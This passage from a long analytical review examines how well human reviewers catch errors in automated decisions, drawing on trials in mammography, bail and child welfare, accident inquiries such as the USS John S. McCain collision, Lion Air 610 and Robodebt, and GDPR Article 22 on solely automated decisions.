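A retrospective British study used software differently and got a less impressive result. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took the records of 50,000 women from two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google system. Pairs of readers then settled the disputed cases, as they would in normal practice.

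Before the pairs reviewed the flags, the first reader and the software had together flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings. After the review, only 9% were still flagged. The share of healthy women flagged fell from 11.8% to 3.2%. The pairs dismissed about 73% of both the false alarms and the correct early warnings, so for these cancers their review did little to separate correct flags from false ones. They did far better on cancers that the original screening had found, and kept 92% of those.

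Warren and colleagues checked 84 cancers that the software had flagged and the pairs had dismissed. In 36 of them, the software had marked the wrong place, so a reader who found nothing at the mark was correct about it. The other 48 look more like failures of review. Overall, the version with software was about as accurate as two human readers, and the researchers estimated that it needed 40% less reading time.

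The Swedish gain is also larger than usual. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screenings in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. Programmes with AI found about as many cancers as double reading (ratio 1.01, interval 0.96 to 1.07).

Some of the largest studies did not randomize. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women in Germany. According to a review, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. But the radiologists chose when to use it. If they used it more often for some kinds of scan or at some times of day, the two groups of women would have differed from the start. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but others could remain.

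### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

Missing outcomes are a harder problem for courts. A judge who sets cash bail never finds out whether the defendant would have behaved well if released without bail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The rent office has the same problem with claims it never investigates.

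Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) partly avoided this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. They studied the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses a defendant's age and criminal record to rate the risk of missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw the assessment in only a randomly chosen half of cases. Defendants did not know which half they were in.

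Suppose each half contains 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 600, of whom 480 stay out of trouble and 120 commit a new crime. With it, she releases 650, of whom 520 stay out of trouble and 130 commit a new crime. Nobody knows how many defendants in either half would have stayed out of trouble if released, but randomization makes that number, *N*, about the same in both. The judge has then set needless bail for *N* − 480 people without the score and *N* − 520 with it. *N* cancels out when we compare the two, so the score prevents about 40 needless bail decisions but adds 10 harmful releases.

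In the real data, an interim set of 1,891 first arrests, the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate for any of the three outcomes. The researchers also estimated limits on how well the recommendations would have done alone, and found that they would have done worse than the judge, mainly because they would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. The local formula sets the threshold for recommending bail, so this result may be due more to a strict threshold than to how well the score ranks defendants.

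An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It reported evidence, which the researchers called only suggestive, that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. The small average effect could therefore hide changes in opposite directions.

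The same judge decided cases with and without the score, a weakness that Wang and Baiocchi warn about. If seeing the score led her to put more weight on old convictions, she could have done so in every case, and comparing the two sets of cases would not have revealed the effect. The original researchers looked for such carry-over and found none, but they acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

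In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger experiment with the same assessment, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decide from the paperwork without a hearing. The judges set cash bail less often when they saw the score. Whether the score improved decisions therefore depended on how much harm the researchers attributed to bail itself, with greater harm favouring the score.

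Imai and colleagues also argue that judges need to know how bail would change a defendant's behavior, which a risk score doesn't measure. The score only predicts what the defendant will do if released. Two defendants may have the same score because each has a 30% risk of a new arrest if released. If bail would cut the first one's risk to 10% but leave the second one's at 30%, there is a case for bail only for the first. A judge who departs from the score for this reason may be right even when the score's prediction is accurate.

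In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed other studies of courts and likewise concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Who overrides well

Judges can also differ widely even when the average effect is small. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined judges' overrides of a bail algorithm. Courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release many more people than others. The researchers used these differences to estimate what would have happened if defendants detained by stricter judges had been released.

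Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. The researchers call their evidence for these explanations suggestive, but it agrees with the formal models, in which a reviewer adds most when she knows something the machine doesn't.

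The finding makes it hard to write a general rule about overrides. A court that banned them would lose the good judges' corrections, but encouraging them would also lead to more bad overrides. A court could in principle give more discretion to judges with good records, but estimating one judge's record takes many cases and the same statistical correction for missing outcomes.

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than most of these judges in one important respect. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the staff who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Because of a technical fault, some of the information behind the risk scores they saw was miscalculated. The researchers worked out the correct scores and compared both versions with the workers' decisions.

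The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions matched the corrected scores better than the scores they saw. Gupta (2020), summarizing the paper in *Research summary* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, says this was because the workers could look up the correct family history in the county's records and had long experience making these decisions without the software.

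Virginia Eubanks described caseworkers in this county who felt tempted to move their own estimates towards the software's. The two accounts are compatible, because a worker may move her estimate towards a plausible score and still reject one that contradicts the case file.

The fault was accidental, which makes this an unusually good test of whether workers spot errors. But the researchers judged the workers against the corrected score, which is only an estimate of risk. If the corrected score and the workers were wrong in the same way, the comparison could not have revealed it. The county also has no full investigation of the calls that its workers screened out.

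### What an override rate leaves out

Organisations often know how many times staff overrode the machine, because the software logs it, but not how many of those overrides were right. Some recorded override rates are very low. Poland once used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures publicized by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. In Spain, a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that police kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases when they used VioGén, a system that rates the danger to victims of domestic violence.

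These low rates may reflect rubber-stamping. Polish clerks reportedly lacked time, worried about their supervisors' reaction and believed that the software was objective. But the rates would also be low if clerks checked thoroughly and the software was rarely wrong.

High override rates are equally ambiguous. If software gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, an excellent reviewer and a careless one could both override 20% of its decisions. The excellent reviewer overrides the 200 wrong ones and leaves no errors. The careless reviewer overrides 200 at random, which corrects about 40 errors and creates about 160 new ones. That leaves about 680 right decisions, 120 fewer than the software alone.

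The bail experiments reveal another problem, because they recorded how often judges disagreed with a recommendation that they couldn't see.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the score hidden | 30.1% | 57.7% |
| Disagreement with the score shown | 24.5% | 51.7% |
| Usual direction of disagreement | judge more lenient | judge harsher |

Showing judges the score reduced their disagreement with it by about six percentage points in both Utah and Dane County. When shown the score, the Utah judges still went against it about twice as often as the Dane County judge, so the second row alone might suggest that it had much less influence in Utah. Most of the "overrides" were decisions that the judges would have made without the score.

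The Utah judges rejected the score's recommendations for release without cash bail more often than these averages suggest. Even after seeing the score, they set bail in about 72% of those cases. That rate could reflect excessive harshness or a sensible response to details in the police officer's statement.

Evidence about what the reviewer did is more useful. In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum) that doctors at the health insurer had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the article's account of its process. Nobody can examine a medical file in 1.2 seconds, though a long review time doesn't prove that a reviewer looked for errors, as the experiment with emissions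 figures showed.

An employer can also leave people out of the most important decisions. In March 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published a report on automated recruitment. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarizes the report's findings from voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers. Many of them described their software as support for human decisions, but the regulator found that people often had no meaningful involvement and that the tools were in effect making the decisions.

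An employer's software might reject 900 of 1,000 applicants and pass the other 100 to a recruiter. If she disagrees with the software's ranking of 30 of them, her override rate is 30%, which looks healthy even though nobody has reviewed the 900 rejections. The employer also needs to count those rejections and have someone read a random sample of them without seeing the score.

The regulator's evidence also has a selection problem, because employers volunteered to take part and those with the worst practices had reason to stay away. The findings are therefore a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is, but they are also less likely to come only from the worst offenders.

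### Look-alikes from a face search

In face recognition, the machine's errors are difficult for a reviewer to catch because of how the software finds possible matches. An investigator submits a picture of an unknown person, and the software compares it with every face in a database. It converts each face into a list of numbers, measures how close the lists are and returns the closest faces as candidates. The reviewer then decides whether one of the candidates is the person in the picture.

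Searching for faces that match a picture can work very well if the right person is in the database. Otherwise, the list of matches contains only the strangers who most resemble the person in the picture. If one stranger in 100,000 looks similar enough to fool a careful reviewer, a witness who picks a suspect out of a group of ten is unlikely to encounter such a double. But a database of ten million faces would contain about 100 of them, and the software is designed to put them at the top of the list.

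The reviewer therefore gets the hardest comparisons that the database can supply. Her accuracy on randomly chosen pairs of faces, most of which look nothing alike, is a poor guide to her accuracy on these. Her errors are also likely to correlate with the machine's, because both go by appearance, so her agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. A travel record or an alibi would be separate evidence.

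In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed people candidate lists from a system that checks passport applications for identity fraud, and asked whether the applicant's face appeared among the candidates. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. These error rates were much higher than in earlier studies of matching unfamiliar faces.

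Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. Experience alone evidently didn't teach the officers to do the task well, perhaps because an officer who wrongly clears a fraudulent application rarely finds out. The examiners' results suggest that training or careful recruitment can help, although their effects can't be separated in this study.

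These error rates come from a test in which the researchers knew the right answers, and the software and photographs are more than a decade old. Newer software is better at finding a person who is in the database, but when the person is absent, the better search may return more convincing look-alikes.

### Skills after routine use

Using a machine every day may change staff's own abilities. The best-known measurement of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight possible growths on the video as the doctor works. Sánchez cites a randomized trial in which such software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

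*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 10).

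These doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a drop this large in three months would be worrying. They may have come to rely on the software to point out growths and searched less actively without it. This would be the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted for operators of automatic plants, although it happened much faster than she expected.

There are other possible explanations. The two periods involved different patients, and the later group may have had fewer adenomas. The centres were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies, including those done with the software, compared with 795 in the first, and hurried or tired doctors find less. Sánchez classes the result as a signal from a single before-and-after study, which doesn't establish how large or lasting any loss of skill is.

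The study had no comparison group of doctors who never had the software over the same months, so it could not measure what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. The six-point drop combines the effects of any lost skill and everything else that changed at those centres. A trial that gave only some doctors the software, then tested all of them unaided, could separate these effects.

Loss of skill could also distort trials of the software. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read scans with or without the software, so the same people read for both groups. If using the software had weakened their unaided reading, they would have found fewer cancers in the standard group, whose scans were read without it, and the software would have looked better than it was. There is no sign that this happened, as they found 5.0 cancers per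 1,000 women in the standard group, about the same as the programme had found before the trial.

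## Accident reports and public inquiries

Trials measure how often people and machines make errors when working together, but they rarely show how a particular error went uncaught. After a disaster, investigators can collect instrument recordings, internal emails and testimony, and work out what each person knew at each handoff.

### A light that showed only the command

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened and stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

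The valve's indicator light depended on the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. Valves usually close on command, so the light would usually have been right. But it was useless when the valve stuck, even though the company had installed it after an incident a year earlier in which the valve stuck open.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. About 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the system's capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes. The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, and the accident would have stayed minor if they had left the emergency pumps running.

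Information was also lost between the company and its operators, which a better light would not have prevented. The company believed that in an incident a year earlier the coolant had reached saturation, the point at which it boils at the system's pressure. Boiling can leave the reactor core uncovered. The company did not emphasise this danger to the operators, who failed to recognise it when the coolant reached saturation again.

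### A destroyer with working steering

Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking slower ships in the Singapore Strait. The helmsman was both steering and setting the engine speed. The captain had ordered the steering into "backup manual" mode, which let any control station take over the steering without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had it.

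In *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain*, Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau (2018) reconstructed the last minutes before the collision from the ships' recorded data.

| Time | What happened | What the crew missed |
|---|---|---|
| About 5:20 | The captain sees the helmsman struggling and has a second sailor, the lee helmsman, take over the throttles | |
| 5:20:40 | Steering is now at the lee helmsman's station too | The helmsman doesn't realise that it has moved |
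| About 5:21 | The helmsman can't steer and reports a loss of steering | Nobody on the bridge checks whether the steering has failed |
| About 5:22 | The captain orders the ship to slow down | The transfer has unlinked the two throttles, so the lee helmsman slows only the left engine |
| About 5:23 | Sailors at an emergency station in the stern take control and turn the rudder 33° left as a test | Control has moved several times, and the bridge is probably unsure who has it |
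| 5:23:58 | The tanker *Alnic MC* hits the destroyer's left side | |

Ten sailors died, although the crew had steering available the whole time, according to *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a summary by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

The helmsman knew that his wheel had no effect, but he reported a diagnosis, "loss of steering", and the crew responded with the emergency procedure for broken steering. If he had reported only that his wheel wasn't responding, somebody might have looked at the other consoles. The crew also lost a small piece of the helmsman's knowledge. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, he had been holding the rudder 1 to 4 degrees to the right to compensate for the current. Nobody kept up this correction after the transfer, so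 the ship began to turn left, towards the tanker.

An emergency button at the helm would have restored control. The NTSB judged that pressing it would probably have prevented the collision, according to findings reprinted in the magazine PassageMaker. The helmsman later told investigators he thought the button would send control to the stern. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and several sailors on watch were on loan from a destroyer with a different steering system.

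### A system missing from the manual

The *McCain*'s crew knew about the system they misunderstood, but Boeing 737 MAX pilots had to deal with automatic software that their manuals and training had not mentioned. The software, called MCAS, pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

On October 29, 2018, MCAS acted on false readings and forced down Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta. All 189 people on board died. The Los Angeles Times (2019) summarizes the Indonesian investigators' final report, which found that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when it malfunctioned.

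Information went missing at several handoffs before the flight. A supplier in Florida had sold the airline a second-hand sensor, and nobody tested it properly before mechanics installed it. AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash* (2019) adds that the records of problems on earlier flights were incomplete, so the last crew took over an aircraft that was unfit to fly. In the air, the faulty sensor triggered warnings about the speed and altitude readings, but the pilots did not know about MCAS, so they could not easily connect these warnings with the nose being forced down. The Independent quotes the investigators as concluding that the missing information made the problem difficult to diagnose.

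Bainbridge worried that operators would be out of practice when they had to take over from a machine. The Lion Air pilots had a more basic difficulty, because they didn't know the system was acting and so could not deliberately take over from it.

Telling the pilots about it might not have been enough, because a person can know what a machine is doing wrong and still be unable to stop it. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, after Boeing had alerted airlines to the problem. According to The Independent's account of the Indonesian report, at high speed the pilots could not overcome the force pushing the nose down.

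### One annual figure for 26 fortnights

Government offices leave fewer instrument recordings than ships and aircraft do, but far more memos. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded that people repay welfare benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the scheme calculated debts. Benefits depended on recipients' income in each fortnight, which they reported to the Department of Human Services. The tax office had an annual figure from each employer. The scheme's software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and treated any excess over the reported income as a sign of underreporting.

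Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, which the software averages to $500 for each of the 26 fortnights. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $300 a fortnight, the software calculates that the government overpaid her by $100 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed. It sends her a bill for $1,300 plus a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing.

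The department already had the more detailed information in the student's fortnightly reports. The annual figure could only show that something might be worth checking, and staff had previously used it that way. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview in which the royal commission into the scheme describes the change. Officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give more precise figures.

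Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Recipients now had to go online and disprove the figure themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years before. The department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials had reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed their annual figure, but nobody warned them that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with, had debts based on averages.

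AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts and notifying people of them. The change removed the person who could have phoned the student and asked when she had worked.

### The warning that never reached Cabinet

Information about Robodebt also got lost high up in the government. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the royal commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. Ministers still received the conclusion in a February 2015 memo from Human Services, which told them that the scheme would need new legislation.

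The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. Cabinet therefore approved a plan without knowing that averaging was its main feature or that government lawyers doubted the plan was legal.

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme. Social Services first sent him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging, without the earlier advice against it. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials supplied it but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. He concluded that the scheme complied with the law. Averaging continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the scheme did not comply with the law.

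The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It concluded that one had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and that the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four.

The formal models treat lost information as a result of compression or noise, and the Three Mile Island light fits that description. But at least some of what Cabinet and the Ombudsman didn't know about Robodebt was deliberately withheld, and a clearer form or a more detailed screen does little to prevent that. The Ombudsman was a human reviewer with legal expertise and plenty of time, but he depended on the departments he was reviewing for evidence.

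### Flags without reasons

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's software scored applications for risk and staff reviewed the individual applications it flagged, but nobody told them the reasons for the flags. An official who knew that an application had been flagged for, say, an unusual number of childcare hours could have phoned the nursery to check. Without a reason, she could only search the whole file for something wrong.

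An official who searches a flagged application for problems will often find one, because many honest applications contain a missing signature or a miscalculated sum. The official can then report a problem unrelated to the flag, which makes the flag look justified and the software look more accurate than it is. The consequences for Dutch families were severe, because the authority often demanded back a whole year's benefits over small mistakes.

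For a time, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to identify fraud without human involvement. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that the state later re-examined 22,427 of these cases and found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a major fault in importing data from other computers, which meant that MiDAS often issued findings without all the information it needed. This may partly explain the errors.

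The agency then reviewed most of the remaining cases. By May 2017 it had reversed about 47.5% of those it had examined that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). SBAM, a small-business association, described these as cases in which MiDAS had "some level of involvement", which implies that people had done part of the work. These figures alone do not show that human involvement cut the error rate from 93% to less than half.

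The figures can't support that conclusion, because nobody assigned cases to people or to the software at random. Suppose staff handled 1,000 flagged claims with unusually strong evidence, of which 525 were fraudulent. If they confirmed every flag without reading the claim, 47.5% of their fraud findings would be wrong, and their review would have achieved nothing.

Suppose instead that staff received claims just like the fully automated ones, with only 70 fraudulent claims per 1,000. If they kept all 70 and dismissed 867 of the 930 false accusations, 133 findings would remain, and 63 of them, also about 47%, would be wrong. But these reviewers would have saved hundreds of people from false accusations. The published percentages fit both cases because they leave out the flagged claims that staff dismissed.

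The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so this figure is weak evidence about those who didn't. Many people also couldn't appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly.

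From August 2015, the agency required trained staff to review every potential fraud case. It could have measured what that review achieved by recording the staff's decisions on a random sample of flagged cases and having independent investigators determine which of those cases were fraud.

### One word from Michigan to Texas

Driverless taxis have created a new kind of handoff, in which a car sends a request for advice to a person elsewhere. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing red lights and had extended its stop arms, so the law required traffic in both directions to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on the bus's cameras.

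The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo's software sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed the bus, the assistant replied "No", and the Waymo drove past with the stop arms still out. A car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The software's decision was right, and the human answer made it worse. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, this was a real question to an oracle, since the answer determined what the car did. But it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" doesn't show which one the assistant was answering. If she had been required to answer each separately, she might have looked at the signals again. The software could also have asked a second question when the "No" contradicted its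 reason for stopping.

This is speculation about the cause, which the NTSB had not determined as of March 2026. Its account doesn't cover what the assistant could see, how clear the picture was or how many other cars needed her attention. Any of these could matter more than the wording.

There were weak points besides the human reviewer. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 earlier illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled the cars in December to update their software, but the January incident happened afterward. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes another incident on March 25.

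### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person in an automated system can protect everyone else involved, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes her 2019 description of this "moral crumple zone", in which the person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". The person closest to the failure takes the blame, however little control they had, and the organisation and its technology escape much of the damage.

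Two days after the NTSB released its account of the Austin incident, a trade magazine ran a story headlined *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB had not determined this. The human assistant did give a wrong answer, but Waymo decided what to ask her and what the car would do with her reply.

The *McCain* only partly fits Elish's idea of a crumple zone. The captain pleaded guilty to negligence in 2018, as Professional Mariner reports, while the NTSB gave the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause. However, the two sailors at the controls were closer to the failure than the captain was, and he had far more control than Elish's idea implies, even if the Navy had trained his crew badly. He had ordered the steering into the mode that allowed the accidental transfer, and he had the controls rearranged while other ships were close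 by.

The Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash criticised the pilots' performance, but they also called the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), a university's summary of the nine contributing factors, describes Boeing as having set off the chain of events. Much of the responsibility therefore fell on the manufacturer, even though the pilots were the obvious candidates for blame.

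Robodebt had hardly any human operators to blame. The harm fell on welfare recipients, who had no control over the calculation. While the scheme was running, ministers defended it as recovering taxpayers' money from the undeserving. Elish's description covers the human component of a system, which excludes the recipients, but they absorbed the impact in much the same way. Official attention moved to senior people only after a change of government and a royal commission.

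Three Mile Island can't count as a test, because Elish used it to develop the idea.

In these cases, the moral crumple zone describes the early reactions better than the official findings. One reason may be that many investigators are not supposed to assign blame. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau states that its reports should not be used to assign blame, so the lack of a finding about the helmsman's guilt doesn't show that he escaped blame elsewhere. To find out who is usually held responsible for a failure, researchers would have to look at dismissals, prosecutions and lawsuits across a large set of accidents, including little-known ones.

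### What investigators can and cannot see

Inquiries are best at establishing the order of events. Investigators could use the *McCain*'s data to time the transfer of steering to within seconds, which they could not have done by surveying sailors. Inquiries can also connect a failure with decisions made years earlier and far away, such as leaving MCAS out of a manual or a phone number off a letter. An experiment with a single reviewer at a screen would not have uncovered the altered proposal that went to Cabinet.

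Judgments about what somebody should have done are less secure, because investigators already know the outcome. The two agencies that investigated the *McCain* collision disagreed about the tanker's master. The Singapore investigators thought it would have been prudent for him to sound a warning, and that stopping his ship might have given him time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The NTSB found, according to PassageMaker's reprint of its findings, that he could not reasonably have recognised the danger until it was too late to avoid the accident.

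The Singapore investigators tried to guard against hindsight by putting another person in the tanker master's position in a simulator. He too slowed down instead of turning, which suggests that the master's choice was a natural one. However, he ordered the engines full astern, which the master had not done. One person is a very small sample, but the method is good. If the investigators had put twenty sailors at a copy of the destroyer's helm and moved the steering to another console without telling them, they could have learned how many would notice.

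Inquiries also can't show how often a system works. Suppose the crews of one type of ship accidentally transfer steering 1,000 times and recover in all but one case, while the crews of another type do so twice and recover once. Investigators would see one collision from each type and might write very similar reports, although the first crews recover 99.9% of the time and the second only half. gCaptain notes that the *McCain*'s type of control system had operated for years without a major incident because sailors found ways to cope with it, but nobody knows how many accidental transfers they corrected.

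The same gap makes it hard to judge how much each cause mattered. Investigators found that the *McCain*'s crew were tired and poorly trained on their equipment. If most destroyers sailed with crews in the same condition and did not collide, fatigue and poor training might still have been necessary for this accident, but they would be weak predictors of the next one.

Remote assistants' successes are just as hard to see. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica, an assistant called the emergency services and then directed the car to the side of the road. This useful intervention is on record only because there was a collision to investigate. No agency investigates when an assistant correctly tells a car to keep waiting behind a school bus.

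When people handle a problem successfully but don't fully record it, the missing information sometimes contributes directly to a later failure. The Lion Air aircraft had shown problems on previous flights, and the crews had landed it safely. The records of those problems were incomplete, so the last crew could not learn from them.

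## What the law requires of human review

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for one job. Software from an outside vendor scores every applicant from 0 to 100 and puts the top 20 on a shortlist. A recruiter can add anyone else to the list, but she opens and reads only those 20 files before clicking "approve". The company then emails rejections to the other 380 applicants.

Data protection law in the EU, the UK and California has special rules for important decisions that a machine makes with too little human involvement. A company can avoid those rules by involving a person enough. The EU's AI Act regulates software that ranks job applicants because of its purpose, so the Act's duties, including human oversight, apply however carefully a recruiter reviews the rankings.

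### Decisions based "solely" on a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example. An organisation can still make such a decision automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let people state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

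A person can therefore review an application before or after the decision. If a recruiter properly examines the application before the company rejects it, Article 22 does not apply. If a recruiter reconsiders a rejection because the applicant complained, that review is a safeguard under Article 22. A recruiter who hears a complaint may have better information than one who only reads the file. Applicants who complain can explain things that weren't in the software's data, such as the reason for a two-year gap in a CV, but those who don't complain get no benefit from this review.

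Article 22 does not define "solely". Europe's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines from 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The recruiter has the authority, but she considered no data about the 380 people she never looked at. Their rejections therefore look solely automated, even though a human approved the list. Her reading of the 20 shortlisted files doesn't change this, because those people were not rejected.

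The company has a weak argument that it had to automate the sifting of 400 applications. The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist before it can offer anyone a contract, but a recruiter spending five minutes on each of the 400 could read them all in about 33 hours.

### When the score is the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a company that produces scores and leaves the decision to others. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

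The court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also worried that consumers would lose protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

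The same reasoning could make the vendor of the ranking software responsible under Article 22, at least if the vendor calculates the scores and sends them to the company. However, the judgment concerned credit, so applying it to recruitment is an inference. The outcome is also less clear if the company runs the software on its own computers, because one organisation then has the score and makes the decision, and the gap that worried the judges is smaller.

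The court did not specify how much a decision must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. A low override rate would not prove strong reliance, because a recruiter who reads every application may agree with the software.

A recruiter who defers to the ranking still draws strongly on it, even if she defers because it is better than her own judgment. Article 22 gives people some protection from decisions made by machine alone, even when those decisions are good.

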